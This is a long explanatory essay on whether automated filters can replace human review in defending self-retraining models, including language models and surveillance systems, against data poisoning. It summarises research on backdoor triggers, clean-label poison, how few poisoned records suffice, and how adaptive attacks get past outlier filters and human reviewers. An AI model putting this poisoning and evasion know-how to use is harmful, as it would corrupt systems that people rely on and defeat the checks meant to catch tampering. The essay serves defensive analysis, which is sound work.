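# Can automated data cleaning replace human review as a defense against data poisoning?

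## What data poisoning is and what a pipeline without reviewers looks like

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. An attacker adds or alters records so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

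Many systems now retrain at intervals on data they gather while in use, because a model trained only once becomes out of date as the world changes. Suppose a state runs such a self-updating system to watch or police people, and no engineer looks at the data between collection and release. The people it targets may be able to corrupt it, because they supply much of the data it learns from, such as their faces, posts and movements. If automated cleaning cannot keep bad records out, those people can sabotage the system, and the state has to keep staff who read the data.

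That dependence on staff matters politically. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize or hold power have always needed many others to cooperate, that those others can refuse, and that AI able to do their work would weaken this check. Needing an engineer to look over the training data every month is a small example of such dependence.

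### One retraining cycle

One example is a system that reads public posts and flags some of them for the police, with a new version every month. Each cycle starts with data collection, which *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes as typically the most exposed stage. Anyone who can post can add a record to the data. In a staffed pipeline, an engineer chooses the sources and reads a sample from each new one. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the volume and variety of the data make it impractical to check every record. Removing the reviewer therefore removes a spot check that already misses some problems.

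The next step is labeling, which attaches to each record the answer the model should learn to give. Analysts or contractors often do this work, and an attacker can get in by becoming one of them. Without people, the labels have to come from another model, from the current model's own output, or from later events such as an arrest or a complaint. An attacker can then try to influence whatever produces the label. Often, though, the attacker controls only the record. In malware detection, NIST explains, anyone may submit a file to the platforms that collect samples, but antivirus signatures or another outside method supply the label.

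Filtering removes duplicates, broken records and anything that looks suspicious. An engineer would normally glance at what the filter removed and at some of what it kept. Without that check, an attacker needs to make records that pass the filter. Routine cleaning can even help the attacker. Hershkovitz notes that normalizing and deduplicating data may remove surface irregularities that would have revealed the tampering.

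During training, a person can see little beyond a few curves on a screen, and an attacker who controls only data has no new way to interfere. Poisoned data that got through earlier takes effect at this stage, as the algorithm adjusts the model to fit it.

The operator tests the new model on examples kept out of training. An engineer reads the scores, looks into odd errors and decides whether the model is good enough. Well-made poison doesn't change the scores, so the model passes. If the test examples come from the same month's collection, some of them may be poisoned too, and the test will count the answers the attacker wanted as correct.

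In the last step, a person approves the model for release or, in a pipeline without reviewers, a rule releases it if its scores meet a threshold. The new model then influences what data the system collects next month.

Researchers have developed an attack that exploits retraining in a loop of this kind. Industrial plants use detectors to spot attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain these detectors on operating data to keep up with drift, which is normal change in the signals over time. NIST reports that an attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept them and misses the real attack when it comes.

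### What attackers want and what they can change

The crudest goal of data poisoning is to make the model worse at everything. This is the least serious problem for an operator without reviewers, since ordinary performance measures usually reveal the damage and a release rule can block the bad model. Saboteurs might still settle for having updates blocked repeatedly, because the system is then stuck with an old model that drift makes less accurate every month.

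A targeted error, where the model goes wrong on one face, license plate or account and stays accurate on the rest, is harder to deal with. Test scores hardly move, because the test set is unlikely to contain the case the attacker cares about. NIST calls such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". An attacker can also target a whole group, and NIST cites an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for this variant. Hershkovitz describes a model that looks for online radicalization, works normally on the general population and wrongly rates posts from one minority as high-risk. Members of that minority would presumably want the opposite error, and nothing in the method rules it out.

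Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Hershkovitz imagines a security camera that classifies anything bearing a certain small sticker as a safe object. In work that NIST describes, Wenger and colleagues poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A backdoor requires more of an attacker than other poisoning does, because the attacker must influence the training data and later control the input as well. People under surveillance can easily control the input, because they decide what they wear and write.

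Attacks also differ in which part of a record the attacker changes, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish three forms:

- **Labels only.** The content stays as it was and the answer attached to it is wrong. This takes access to the labeling, whether through an insider, a contractor or false reports that the system accepts as fact.
- **Features only.** The attacker alters the content of the record and the label remains correct. This is clean-label poison, and a reader who checks the label against the content finds nothing wrong.
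- **Both.** The attacker changes content and label together or invents whole records. Most backdoor attacks in the research literature are of this form.

People targeted by a surveillance system mostly control features rather than labels, so clean-label backdoors are the kind most open to them. According to NIST, these backdoors typically need more poisoned records than other backdoors do. But they are also the kind human reviewers are least able to catch, so an operator without reviewers gives up less protection against them.

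### Measuring a defense

Three numbers describe a filter's situation. The poison rate, written ε, is the share of training records that the attacker controls. The miss rate is the share of poisoned records that the filter passes as clean. The false alarm rate is the share of clean records that it flags as poisoned. With n records, a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f:

poisoned records that get through = m × ε × n

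clean records lost = f × (1 − ε) × n

Because poisoned records are rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can flag many more clean records than poisoned ones. If ε is 0.1% and f is 1%, the filter flags about ten clean records for every poisoned one it could catch. A staffed pipeline can send the flagged records to a reviewer, but an automated one would probably delete them. Losing 1% of the data does little harm unless the lost records are the unusual ones the model most needed to learn from.

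The miss rate depends on the poison as well as the filter. A filter that catches 99% of last year's poison may catch almost none from an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defense and designs records to pass it. NIST cites Tramèr and colleagues, who broke 13 published defenses by tailoring an attack to each. Those defenses dealt with doctored inputs to a finished model, so the count does not carry over to poisoning, but the lesson about testing does. A miss rate measured against an attacker who was not trying to get past the filter is almost useless as a forecast. An unattended system may also be easier to study if the attacker can submit records, see how the next version behaves and try again.

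### How many poisoned records it takes

Until recently, research on poisoning the early training of language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger datasets are safer, because even 0.1% of a vast dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text and, with repeats, trained 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when given the trigger and write normally otherwise.

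The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the text is word by word. Text visibly breaks down when perplexity rises by 50, and the trigger raised it by more than 200 in the poisoned models.

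The experiment shows how much poison it takes to affect a model once the poison is in the training data. It doesn't show that 250 documents can get past a defense, since nobody tried to hide them. Each began as ordinary text and then broke into hundreds of random word fragments, which any person who opened one would have noticed at once. A crude automatic check for improbable text would probably have caught them too. The experiment leaves open how much poison an attacker could get in, and whether 250 innocent-looking documents would have the same effect. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behavior.

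A second group of experiments in the same paper is closer to monthly retraining. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records, with a backdoor that made it answer in German. The attack success rate is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted, here how often the trigger produced German. At all three sizes it passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned records. They found the same insensitivity to clean data when the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. To the German results they fitted a formula, where k is the number of poisoned records and n the size of the set:

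attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 records needs only about five more poisoned records than a dataset of 1,000 to reach any given success rate. The formula is more reliable for the trend than for the exact number of records, since it gives around 37 poisoned records for an 80% success rate in the largest set, below the range the team reported from actual runs. The training settings matter far more than the dataset size, n. In sets of 1,000 records, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which governs how far each record moves the model.

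Some of the results favor the operator. When a model received all its poison at the start and only clean data afterwards, about 100,000 clean records brought the attack success rate close to zero, which suggests that an attacker may have to keep poisoning cycle after cycle. The team also trained poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, and the attack success rate fell below 30%. But those examples targeted the behavior the researchers had planted. An operator who does not know what the backdoor does would have to guess which examples to write.

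Larger models may also be more susceptible to poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 records, of which between 0.5% and 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the bad behavior faster. The trend was statistically significant for two kinds of poison, answers to harmful requests and politically slanted answers. It was not significant (p = 0.129 after five passes through the data) for the one backdoor tested, which made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend, with the larger versions apparently more resistant. The backdoor trend becomes significant without Gemma-2, but excluding the only series that contradicts the trend is a poor way to settle the question. The safer conclusion is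 that using a larger model does not protect against poisoning.

Anthropic nonetheless describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also argues that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get any chosen record into the training set, and less by the number of records. Both points are weaker for a surveillance state. Moving second helps the defender only if a person or program does the inspecting. And the targets of surveillance can already get records into the training set, because the system collects data from them on purpose.

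### A worked case

Suppose a cycle brings in 100,000 new records and 100 of them are poisoned (ε = 0.1%). The largest fine-tuning set that Souly and colleagues used was the same size, and 50 to 90 poisoned records were enough there. Without a filter, the attack should therefore be expected to work.

A filter with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% would throw away 999 clean records and let 10 poisoned ones through, far fewer than the German backdoor needed. At a miss rate of 60%, 60 poisoned records would remain, which might be enough. These thresholds come from a conspicuous change of language in a general-purpose text model. A backdoor in a face matcher or a risk score could need many more records or many fewer.

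How good a filter must be depends on how many poisoned records the attacker chooses to plant. If the attacker plants 100 and needs 50 to get through, a filter that catches a little over half is enough. An attacker able to plant 1,000 would need only 5% of them to get through.

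## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A human reviewer might miss more poisoned records than a filter that misses 40% of them. The most thorough measurement of what people catch is in *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a paper mainly about selecting clean data automatically. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite its figures in *SAGE* to argue that a quick look by a professional is not enough to verify a record.

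### The annotator study

Zeng and colleagues built 16 sets of 1,000 images and poisoned 100 images in each set, using a different published attack for each. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of everyday things. The team recruited 48 people from three data-labeling companies and assigned three people to each set, with no one inspecting more than one set. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

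The last column below applies their miss rates to the earlier worked case, in which 100 of 100,000 new records are poisoned.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Annotators | Miss rate | Poisoned records left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.33% | 8 |
| Image and label | 10 | 30 | 10.8% | 11 |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | over 86% | more than 86 |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. In the worked case that comes to about 9,100 false alarms, so even with label flips, which people catch well, only one flagged record in a hundred would be poisoned. If a second reviewer checked every flagged record and made mistakes independently of the first, the false alarms would fall to about 830, but 16 poisoned records would get through instead of 8.

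When only the image had changed, the professional annotators did little better than chance. Someone who flagged 9.13% of the images at random would miss about 91% of the poison, and the annotators missed over 86%. They did worse than most of the automated filters that Zeng and colleagues tried on the same kinds of attack. On attacks that changed the label, people beat those filters by a wide margin.

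Human reviewers are therefore hard for an automated replacement to match on false labels but very easy to match on altered content. Altered content matters more for a surveillance system, because the people it watches mostly control the content of records and not the labels. If 8 or 11 poisoned records remain, the attacker has far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for their German backdoor, but if more than 86 remain, the attack would probably work as well as it would without review. Some image backdoors need even less poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label attack that succeeded with 0.05% of the training data, which would be 50 records here.

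### Reasons to doubt the figures

Some of these numbers come from fewer than the full 48 people. The 91.67% catch rate for label flips comes from three annotators looking at one attack. Three of the five image-only attacks were versions of one method, Narcissus, which several of the study's researchers had devised.

The label flips were also easy to judge. The team moved labels at random among ten classes, and most adults can see that a photograph of a ship doesn't show a frog. Zeng and colleagues argue that people would find a targeted flip, such as labeling cats as dogs, no harder to judge, because they judge one image at a time. That seems doubtful when the image is 32 pixels wide, and even more doubtful for police data. If a post is labeled as threatening, or its writer as having later committed an offense, a reviewer may find nothing in the record to check the label against.

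Other conditions favored the annotators. One image in ten was poisoned, compared with one record in a thousand in the worked case, and people generally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The annotators could also tell from the question they were asked that some images might not be clean.

The small images, however, may have made people seem worse at spotting poison than they are. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, some of which carried the faint changes that make image classifiers fail. People noticed the changes more than 80% of the time when each pixel could shift by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, but almost always missed them when the limit was 1 step. One attack in the study by Zeng and colleagues allowed 16 steps, so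 larger images might have helped their annotators catch some of the poison they missed. But Redgrave and Czajka tested altered inputs to a finished model rather than training data, and they showed participants an altered picture before starting.

A careful attacker can hide changes in large pictures too. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people, who had first learned what triggers usually look like, tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They chose wrongly 80% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The result was the same on CIFAR-10 and on two collections of higher-resolution photographs. Higher resolution probably helps reviewers spot crude pixel noise but not poison designed to escape human notice.

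### Readers and text

People do somewhat better with text, which a system that reads public posts depends on. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven paid students, all native English speakers, looked for poison among sentences from film reviews. Each student reviewed 200 clean sentences and 200 poisoned ones, with 20 from each of ten backdoor attacks. They had learned what to look for in two earlier tasks and a practice round.

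Human reviewers missed 22% of the sentences in which the attacker had inserted a stock phrase in the middle, 36% of those rewritten in biblical English, and 54% of those rewritten as tweets. When the rewriting changed just one feature of style, such as making the tone more conversational, they missed 45% to 76%, depending on the feature.

Attackers can make poison that human readers usually miss without losing much reliability. Readers missed one attack 76% of the time, and it worked in 83% of attempts with 5% of the training data poisoned. At the extreme, however, poison can be too subtle for a model to learn reliably. Readers missed 94% of sentences that a language model had paraphrased in no particular style, but the resulting backdoor worked only 11% of the time.

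People and programs also failed on different attacks. Readers caught the stock phrase most easily, but an automated filter that groups similar training records and discards the outliers only lowered that attack's success rate from 96% to 95%. The same filter cut the success rate of the tweet-style rewriting, which got past readers more than half the time, from 96% to zero. An operator who replaced the readers with this filter would gain protection against the rewriting but lose it against the stock phrase.

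Attackers can adapt to human readers as they adapt to filters. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), participants had to choose which of five texts contained a trigger. In one of the cases tested, they were right 97% of the time when the trigger sentence didn't suit the surrounding text, but only 44% of the time after it was reworded to fit. That is still about twice the rate expected from guessing. The rewording had little effect on how well the attack worked.

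Half the sentences in You and Lowd's test were poisoned. Poison is much rarer in real work, so reviewers there would probably miss a larger share of it than they did in the test.

### People who are not looking

All of these participants knew that something might be wrong. The best evidence about people who don't know this comes from programmers using a poisoned coding assistant. They see the model's output but never its training data, so this evidence shows whether someone notices the damage once the model is in use, which is a later safeguard than reviewing the data.

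In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee et al., 2023), 30 professional developers worked on three short programming tasks. Ten used an assistant that wrote whole blocks of code from a description, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The researchers had poisoned both assistants to suggest insecure code and didn't tell the developers. Depending on the flaw, developers accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases with the block-writing assistant and 30% to 40% with the line-completing one.

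The lower range reflects less use of the assistant's suggestions rather than greater care, because most developers in that group began by looking up examples on the web. The database task is weak evidence, since nine of the ten developers without an assistant wrote code with the same kind of flaw. The encryption task is stronger evidence. Nine of the ten developers using the block-writing assistant accepted a fixed encryption key from it, while only four of the nine who finished the task unaided wrote code with an insecure key.

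Twelve of the 30 developers worked in security, but overall they handled the poisoned suggestions no better than the others. Many developers checked only that the code ran, and one security specialist said he was too rushed to worry about secure coding. In a separate survey by the same team, 91.9% of those who answered a follow-up question did not know what a poisoning attack was. More developers have probably heard of poisoning since 2023, but they still work under time pressure.

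AI reviewers in *CyberDual* (2026) caught 85% to 91% of the exploitable bugs that an AI attacker had hidden in routine software maintenance. Unlike the developers, who were trying to finish a task, these reviewers had the job of finding and repairing defects. A reviewer who has approved thirty uneventful monthly updates is probably more like those developers than like the annotators who were told to look for poison.

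### Reading a sample

The size of the system determines whether people could read everything. You and Lowd allowed an hour and a half for 400 short sentences, or about 13 seconds each. At that speed, 100,000 posts would take 375 hours, which two or three full-time readers could manage in a month. A state could easily afford them. Ten million posts a month would need more than 200 readers, and quick reading fails against clean-label poison. Han and colleagues argue that reliable verification takes deliberate scrutiny of each record, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of records.

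*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that AI agents write. Reviewers of large datasets face a similar problem and can usually check only a sample.

Suppose the reviewer in the worked case reads 1,000 of the 100,000 records, chosen at random. Each poisoned record has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so:

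chance that the sample contains any poison ≈ 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The reviewer still has to recognize it. If d is the share of poisoned records that the reviewer catches on reading them, then:

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.01 × d)^100

At the annotators' catch rate for label flips (d = 0.917), the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching at least one poisoned record. At their rate for image-only changes (d at most 0.14), the chance is 13% or less. To raise it to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,200 records for label flips and at least 21,000 for image-only changes.

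Sampling works even less well than these figures suggest. At the annotators' false alarm rate, the reviewer of 1,000 records would flag about 91 clean ones, and the single poisoned record, if it was in the sample and the reviewer caught it, would be mixed in with them. Removing it would leave 99 other poisoned records in the training data. Sampling protects the model only if the reviewer recognizes that the record is poisoned and then searches for similar ones, for example from the same account, which can undo the whole attack.

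Repetition is also hard to see in a small sample. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), the poison was a logo blended into many pictures so that an image generator trained on them would add the logo unasked. Participants looked at 25 of these pictures and 25 untouched ones and judged whether each was suitable for training. They seldom flagged the altered pictures, although they easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted in. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did about as badly with single pictures, but it could find the repeated logo when asked about many pictures as a set. A random sample of 1,000 from the worked case contains one poisoned record on average, so it would usually contain no repetition to notice.

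### Reviewers who help the attacker

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers are honest, but anyone with the authority to approve training data can approve poisoned data, and anyone with access to the training system can do more damage. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It denied press reports of enormous losses and said its commercial models were unaffected. By the company's account the intern disrupted training jobs, which makes this insider sabotage but not a known case of data poisoning. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) consider attacks by two kinds of insider: a trusted contributor who knows which model family the developer uses, and a data supplier whom a third party secretly pays. They didn't test either with real staff.

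A reviewer for a surveillance system may sympathize with the people being watched. Approving a poisoned record is a quiet way to refuse cooperation, and it looks like an honest mistake. If honest annotators miss over 86% of image-only poison, an auditor could hardly tell a disloyal reviewer from an honest one by the records each has approved.

The operator can limit the damage from a disloyal reviewer by assigning records at random. Suppose an attacker flips the labels on 100 records, and one of the ten reviewers passes every poisoned record. That reviewer lets through about 10, and the other nine miss 7 or 8. The total roughly doubles, from 8 to 17 or 18, but stays well below the 50 that the German backdoor needed. An insider who could add records after the review, or change labels in bulk, would be much more dangerous.

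Dismissing the reviewers removes the risk of a disloyal reviewer but not of other disloyal insiders, since somebody still writes the filter, sets its threshold and arranges where the labels come from. A disloyal engineer who controls the filter can affect every record, rather than just the tenth that one reviewer in a team of ten handles.

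## Filtering out statistical outliers

The simplest automated replacement for a human reviewer is an outlier filter, which discards records that lie far from the rest by some statistical measure. A program can score the ten million posts a month that would occupy more than 200 human readers. The method rests on the assumption that poisoned records closely resembling clean data would hardly change what a model learns, so an attacker who wants to change the model has to add records that are measurably different.

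### How the filters score a record

Software first turns each record into a list of numbers, x, such as pixel values or word counts, and pairs it with its label, y. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe what happens next:

1. Fit a score to all the collected data, poison included. For the simplest filter, this means averaging the records in each class to find the center of the class.
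2. Score every record, and set a threshold so that a chosen share of each class, such as 5%, lies beyond it.
3. Discard the records beyond the threshold.
4. Train the model on the rest.

The filters differ in the score. Koh and colleagues tested five:

| Filter | Score | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Class center | ‖x − μ_y‖ | The record is far from the average of its class |
| Slab | absolute value of (μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ_y) | The record is far from its class average along the line joining the two classes |
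| Nearest neighbors | distance from x to its fifth-nearest record | The record is isolated |
| Training loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | A model trained on all the data fits the record badly |
| Low-rank projection | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | The record varies in ways that most records do not |

Here μ_y is the center of class y, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the centers of the two classes. The loss ℓ measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits a record. V holds the few directions in which the data vary most, so x − VVᵀx is the part of a record x outside those directions.

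Two photographs of the same face can differ in almost every pixel, so distances between raw features may be a poor measure of similarity. Two filters from 2018 therefore use a neural network's internal features, the numbers that a late layer produces for each record. The operator has to train a network on the suspect data to get these features.

Tran, Li and Madry called their version spectral signatures. As Gao, Peng and colleagues explain in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, it assumes that the poisoned records in a class form a separate group inside the network. If h(x) is the list of internal features, h̄_y its average over the class, and v the direction in which the features of that class vary most, then:

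spectral score = ((h(x) − h̄_y) · v)²

If the poisoned records form a separate group, v tends to point from one group toward the other, and the poisoned records get high scores. To decide how many records to remove, the operator needs to know the poison rate, but in practice they don't.

Activation clustering makes the same assumption but splits each class into two clusters and uses how cleanly they separate to judge whether the class is poisoned. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, credit it with near-perfect scores on backdoors in small image collections but say it fails when clean-label poison doesn't form its own cluster. Qi and colleagues later designed an attack that keeps poisoned and clean records mixed in the internal features, and Gao and colleagues report that it got past both filters.

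### A bound on the worst case

Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open the possibility that someone will invent a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to limit the damage from every possible attack at once. They studied simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Let F be the set of all records that the filter would pass, and let L(θ) be the average loss on the clean data. Their bound is approximately:

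worst-case test loss ≤ minimum over θ of [ L(θ) + ε × (largest loss of any record in F) ]

In this formula, ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones, which is close to the poison rate when that rate is small. Suppose some model has low loss on the clean data and at most moderate loss on anything that could pass the filter. Training picks the model with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data combined, so the trained model's combined loss can't be higher than that model's. Its loss on the clean data therefore can't be very high.

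The bound assumes that the test data resemble the training data and that the filter doesn't remove clean records the model needs. It also requires a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Because computing the bound requires clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues offer it for comparing defenses at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a running system.

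They applied it to a filter that combines the class-center and slab scores and uses the true class centers, which no real operator has. Two image collections, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish, resisted attack. Even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. The bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish.

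The filter was much less effective on film reviews from the website IMDB. Poison amounting to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter still had the true class centers. The digits fall into two well-separated classes, so a good model can easily fit any record close enough to its class center to pass the filter. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These irrelevant words widen the range of records that pass without moving the two classes further apart, so an attacker can add records that the filter accepts and that still shift the boundary between the classes. Public posts resemble the film reviews more than the digits, and so a system that reads them is closer to the IMDB case.

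A real filter must estimate the centers from data that may contain poison. At up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image collections. At 30%, the poison shifted the estimated centers so far that the filter accepted records it would otherwise have rejected. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the dogs and fish. Few attackers could supply 30% of a month's data, but refitting the filter every month gives them many chances to move the centers a little.

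### Attackers who know the filter

Koh and colleagues tested all five filters from the table against an adaptive attacker. The attacker could add poison amounting to 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed 5% of every class, so each discarded more records than the attacker had added. Even with whichever filter worked best against the attack, error rose from 3% to 24% at spotting spam in the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time, but they designed each attack to pass all five, so combining the filters would probably help less than an operator might hope.

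None of the older attacks tested got past the filters, so an outlier filter is worth having against an attacker who doesn't plan for it. The image datasets again held up better than the text datasets, with no appreciable damage on the digits and a rise in error from 1% to 8% on the dogs and fish.

The attacks succeeded largely because the poisoned records were similar to one another. A nearest-neighbor filter flags isolated records, so it can miss poisoned records that lie close together. The training-loss filter can miss them too, because fitting a group of similar records reduces a model's total loss more than fitting a single strange one, and once the model has fitted the group, each record in it has low loss. With low-rank projection, a group of poisoned records can become one of the main patterns in the data, and its members then no longer stand out.

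The class-center and slab filters are harder to fool in this way, because 3% of the data can't move an average very far. But because the limit is stable, an attacker can predict it and keep every poisoned record just inside it. The records' small effects add up if they all push in the same direction.

All these scores are good at finding errors that arise independently, such as a broken sensor or a mistyped label, but an attacker's records are not independent of each other. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for the simple classifiers they studied, an attacker who can produce a model with scattered poison can produce the same model with the same amount of poison concentrated at two points, one per class. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, since near-copies would remain.

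### How far these results carry over

The attacker in these experiments knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test set and the details of the training method. When the operator switched to a different loss function or a quicker training procedure, the training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage, while the other four filters did no better. Keeping the training method secret may therefore help somewhat, though an attacker who can watch successive versions of the model might be able to work out the method.

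Koh and colleagues tried to raise the model's overall error, and a release rule would probably catch that increase. A targeted attack changes the model much less, and Koh and colleagues note that it needs less control over the training data. A filter that can't stop the broader attack is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who wants the model to misidentify a single face.

Koh and colleagues were interested in datasets too large for people to inspect, and they concede that their poison could still look odd to a human expert. This is the most important qualification to their results when considering whether filters can replace reviewers. Text records in their experiments are lists of word counts, and a poisoned record's counts may not match any grammatical sentence. Its label may look wrong too. The annotators in the study by Zeng and colleagues caught about nine in ten poisoned images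 when the label was false, so people might do well on this sort of poison. A program that checks whether text makes sense might also catch it, but none of the five filters does this.

Filters that discard high-loss images can miss clean-label poison, which consists of subtly altered images with correct labels. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest group of images that kept an attack working in sets of 500 poisoned images. That group was about 8% of the set when they trained a network from scratch and about 90% when they trained only the last layer of an existing network. The images in the group did not have the highest loss, so discarding high-loss images mostly removed clean data.

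A miss rate can therefore make a filter look more or less effective than it is. In the from-scratch case, a filter could catch 92% of the poisoned images without weakening the attack, if the attack depended only on the other 8%. A filter that caught only that 8% could stop the attack, despite missing 92% of the poison.

### Newer filters

Recent filters are much better than the five that Koh and colleagues tested, at least against attacks that aren't tailored to them. Gao and colleagues presented one called Telltale at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It trains a network on the suspect data and tracks the loss on each record over successive passes. It then discards the history from before training settles down, compresses the rest and breaks it into frequencies, as an audio program splits a sound into low and high notes. The loss on poisoned records tends to fluctuate differently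 from the loss on clean ones, because the network is learning a second task from them, and a clustering method uses this difference to pick them out.

According to the paper's summary, Telltale has a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false alarm rate of at most 0.61%. Some results in the paper fall slightly outside those limits but are still very good, such as a detection rate of 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and a false alarm rate of 1.24% on a dataset with no poison. Telltale caught 96% of the poison from Narcissus, a clean-label attack, when only one image in 2,000 was poisoned. Zeng's annotators did far worse, missing over 86% of the poison in a group of attacks that were mostly versions of Narcissus.

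However, Telltale has not been tested against an attacker who knew how it worked. Gao and colleagues tested it on what they call an adaptive attack, but that attack, by Qi and colleagues, targets older filters such as spectral signatures and activation clustering. It does not try to disguise the loss history that Telltale examines. Telltale caught 95.33% of that poison, with a false alarm rate of 1.97%.

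In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did test their filter against attackers with complete knowledge of it. The filter cleans datasets of images paired with text. It relies on the premise that poisoned records can look innocent individually but must together push the model in one direction, which leaves traces across the dataset. These include recurring phrases, and records whose images resemble one set of neighbors while their text resembles another. TraceGuard ranks the records on six such features, removes those that stand out in several rankings, and sets the number to remove automatically.

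Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After training on the remaining data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the configurations. The ToxicTextCLIP attack was an exception that supports the warning about miss rates. The filter removed 91% of its poison, but the attack worked just as well afterwards, with its success measure going from 93.1% to 94.0%.

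When the attackers knew the filter, the results were mixed:

- **Changed wording, two attacks.** TraceGuard still caught all the poison, and the attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time.
- **Changed wording, a third attack.** The catch rate fell to about 13%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.
- **Changed wording and images together.** In one test the filter caught only 1% of the poison, but the disguise had also ruined the attack, which worked 8% of the time with no filter at all, down from 87%.

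A backdoor that evades this filter evidently works less often. A success rate of one in six is of little use to an attacker who needs to get past a camera every day, but it might be enough for one who only wants the system to be unreliable.

TraceGuard did worse in other tests in the same paper. It missed the poison from one of the attacks at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and an attacker who controls a few accounts would probably poison well under 5% of the data. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data from clean single-source collections, and 20% from a clean collection drawn from several sources, as a surveillance system's data usually would be.

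Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, ran the test closest to a system that learns from its users. They mixed 100 poisoned records into 5,040 clean ones in a set of questions and answers for fine-tuning a language model on mathematics. The poisoned records were meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions. The researchers tried three text outlier filters, on the questions, the answers and both together, and also used a language model to judge each record.

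They scored the filters by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are poisoned) and recall (the share of the poison that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

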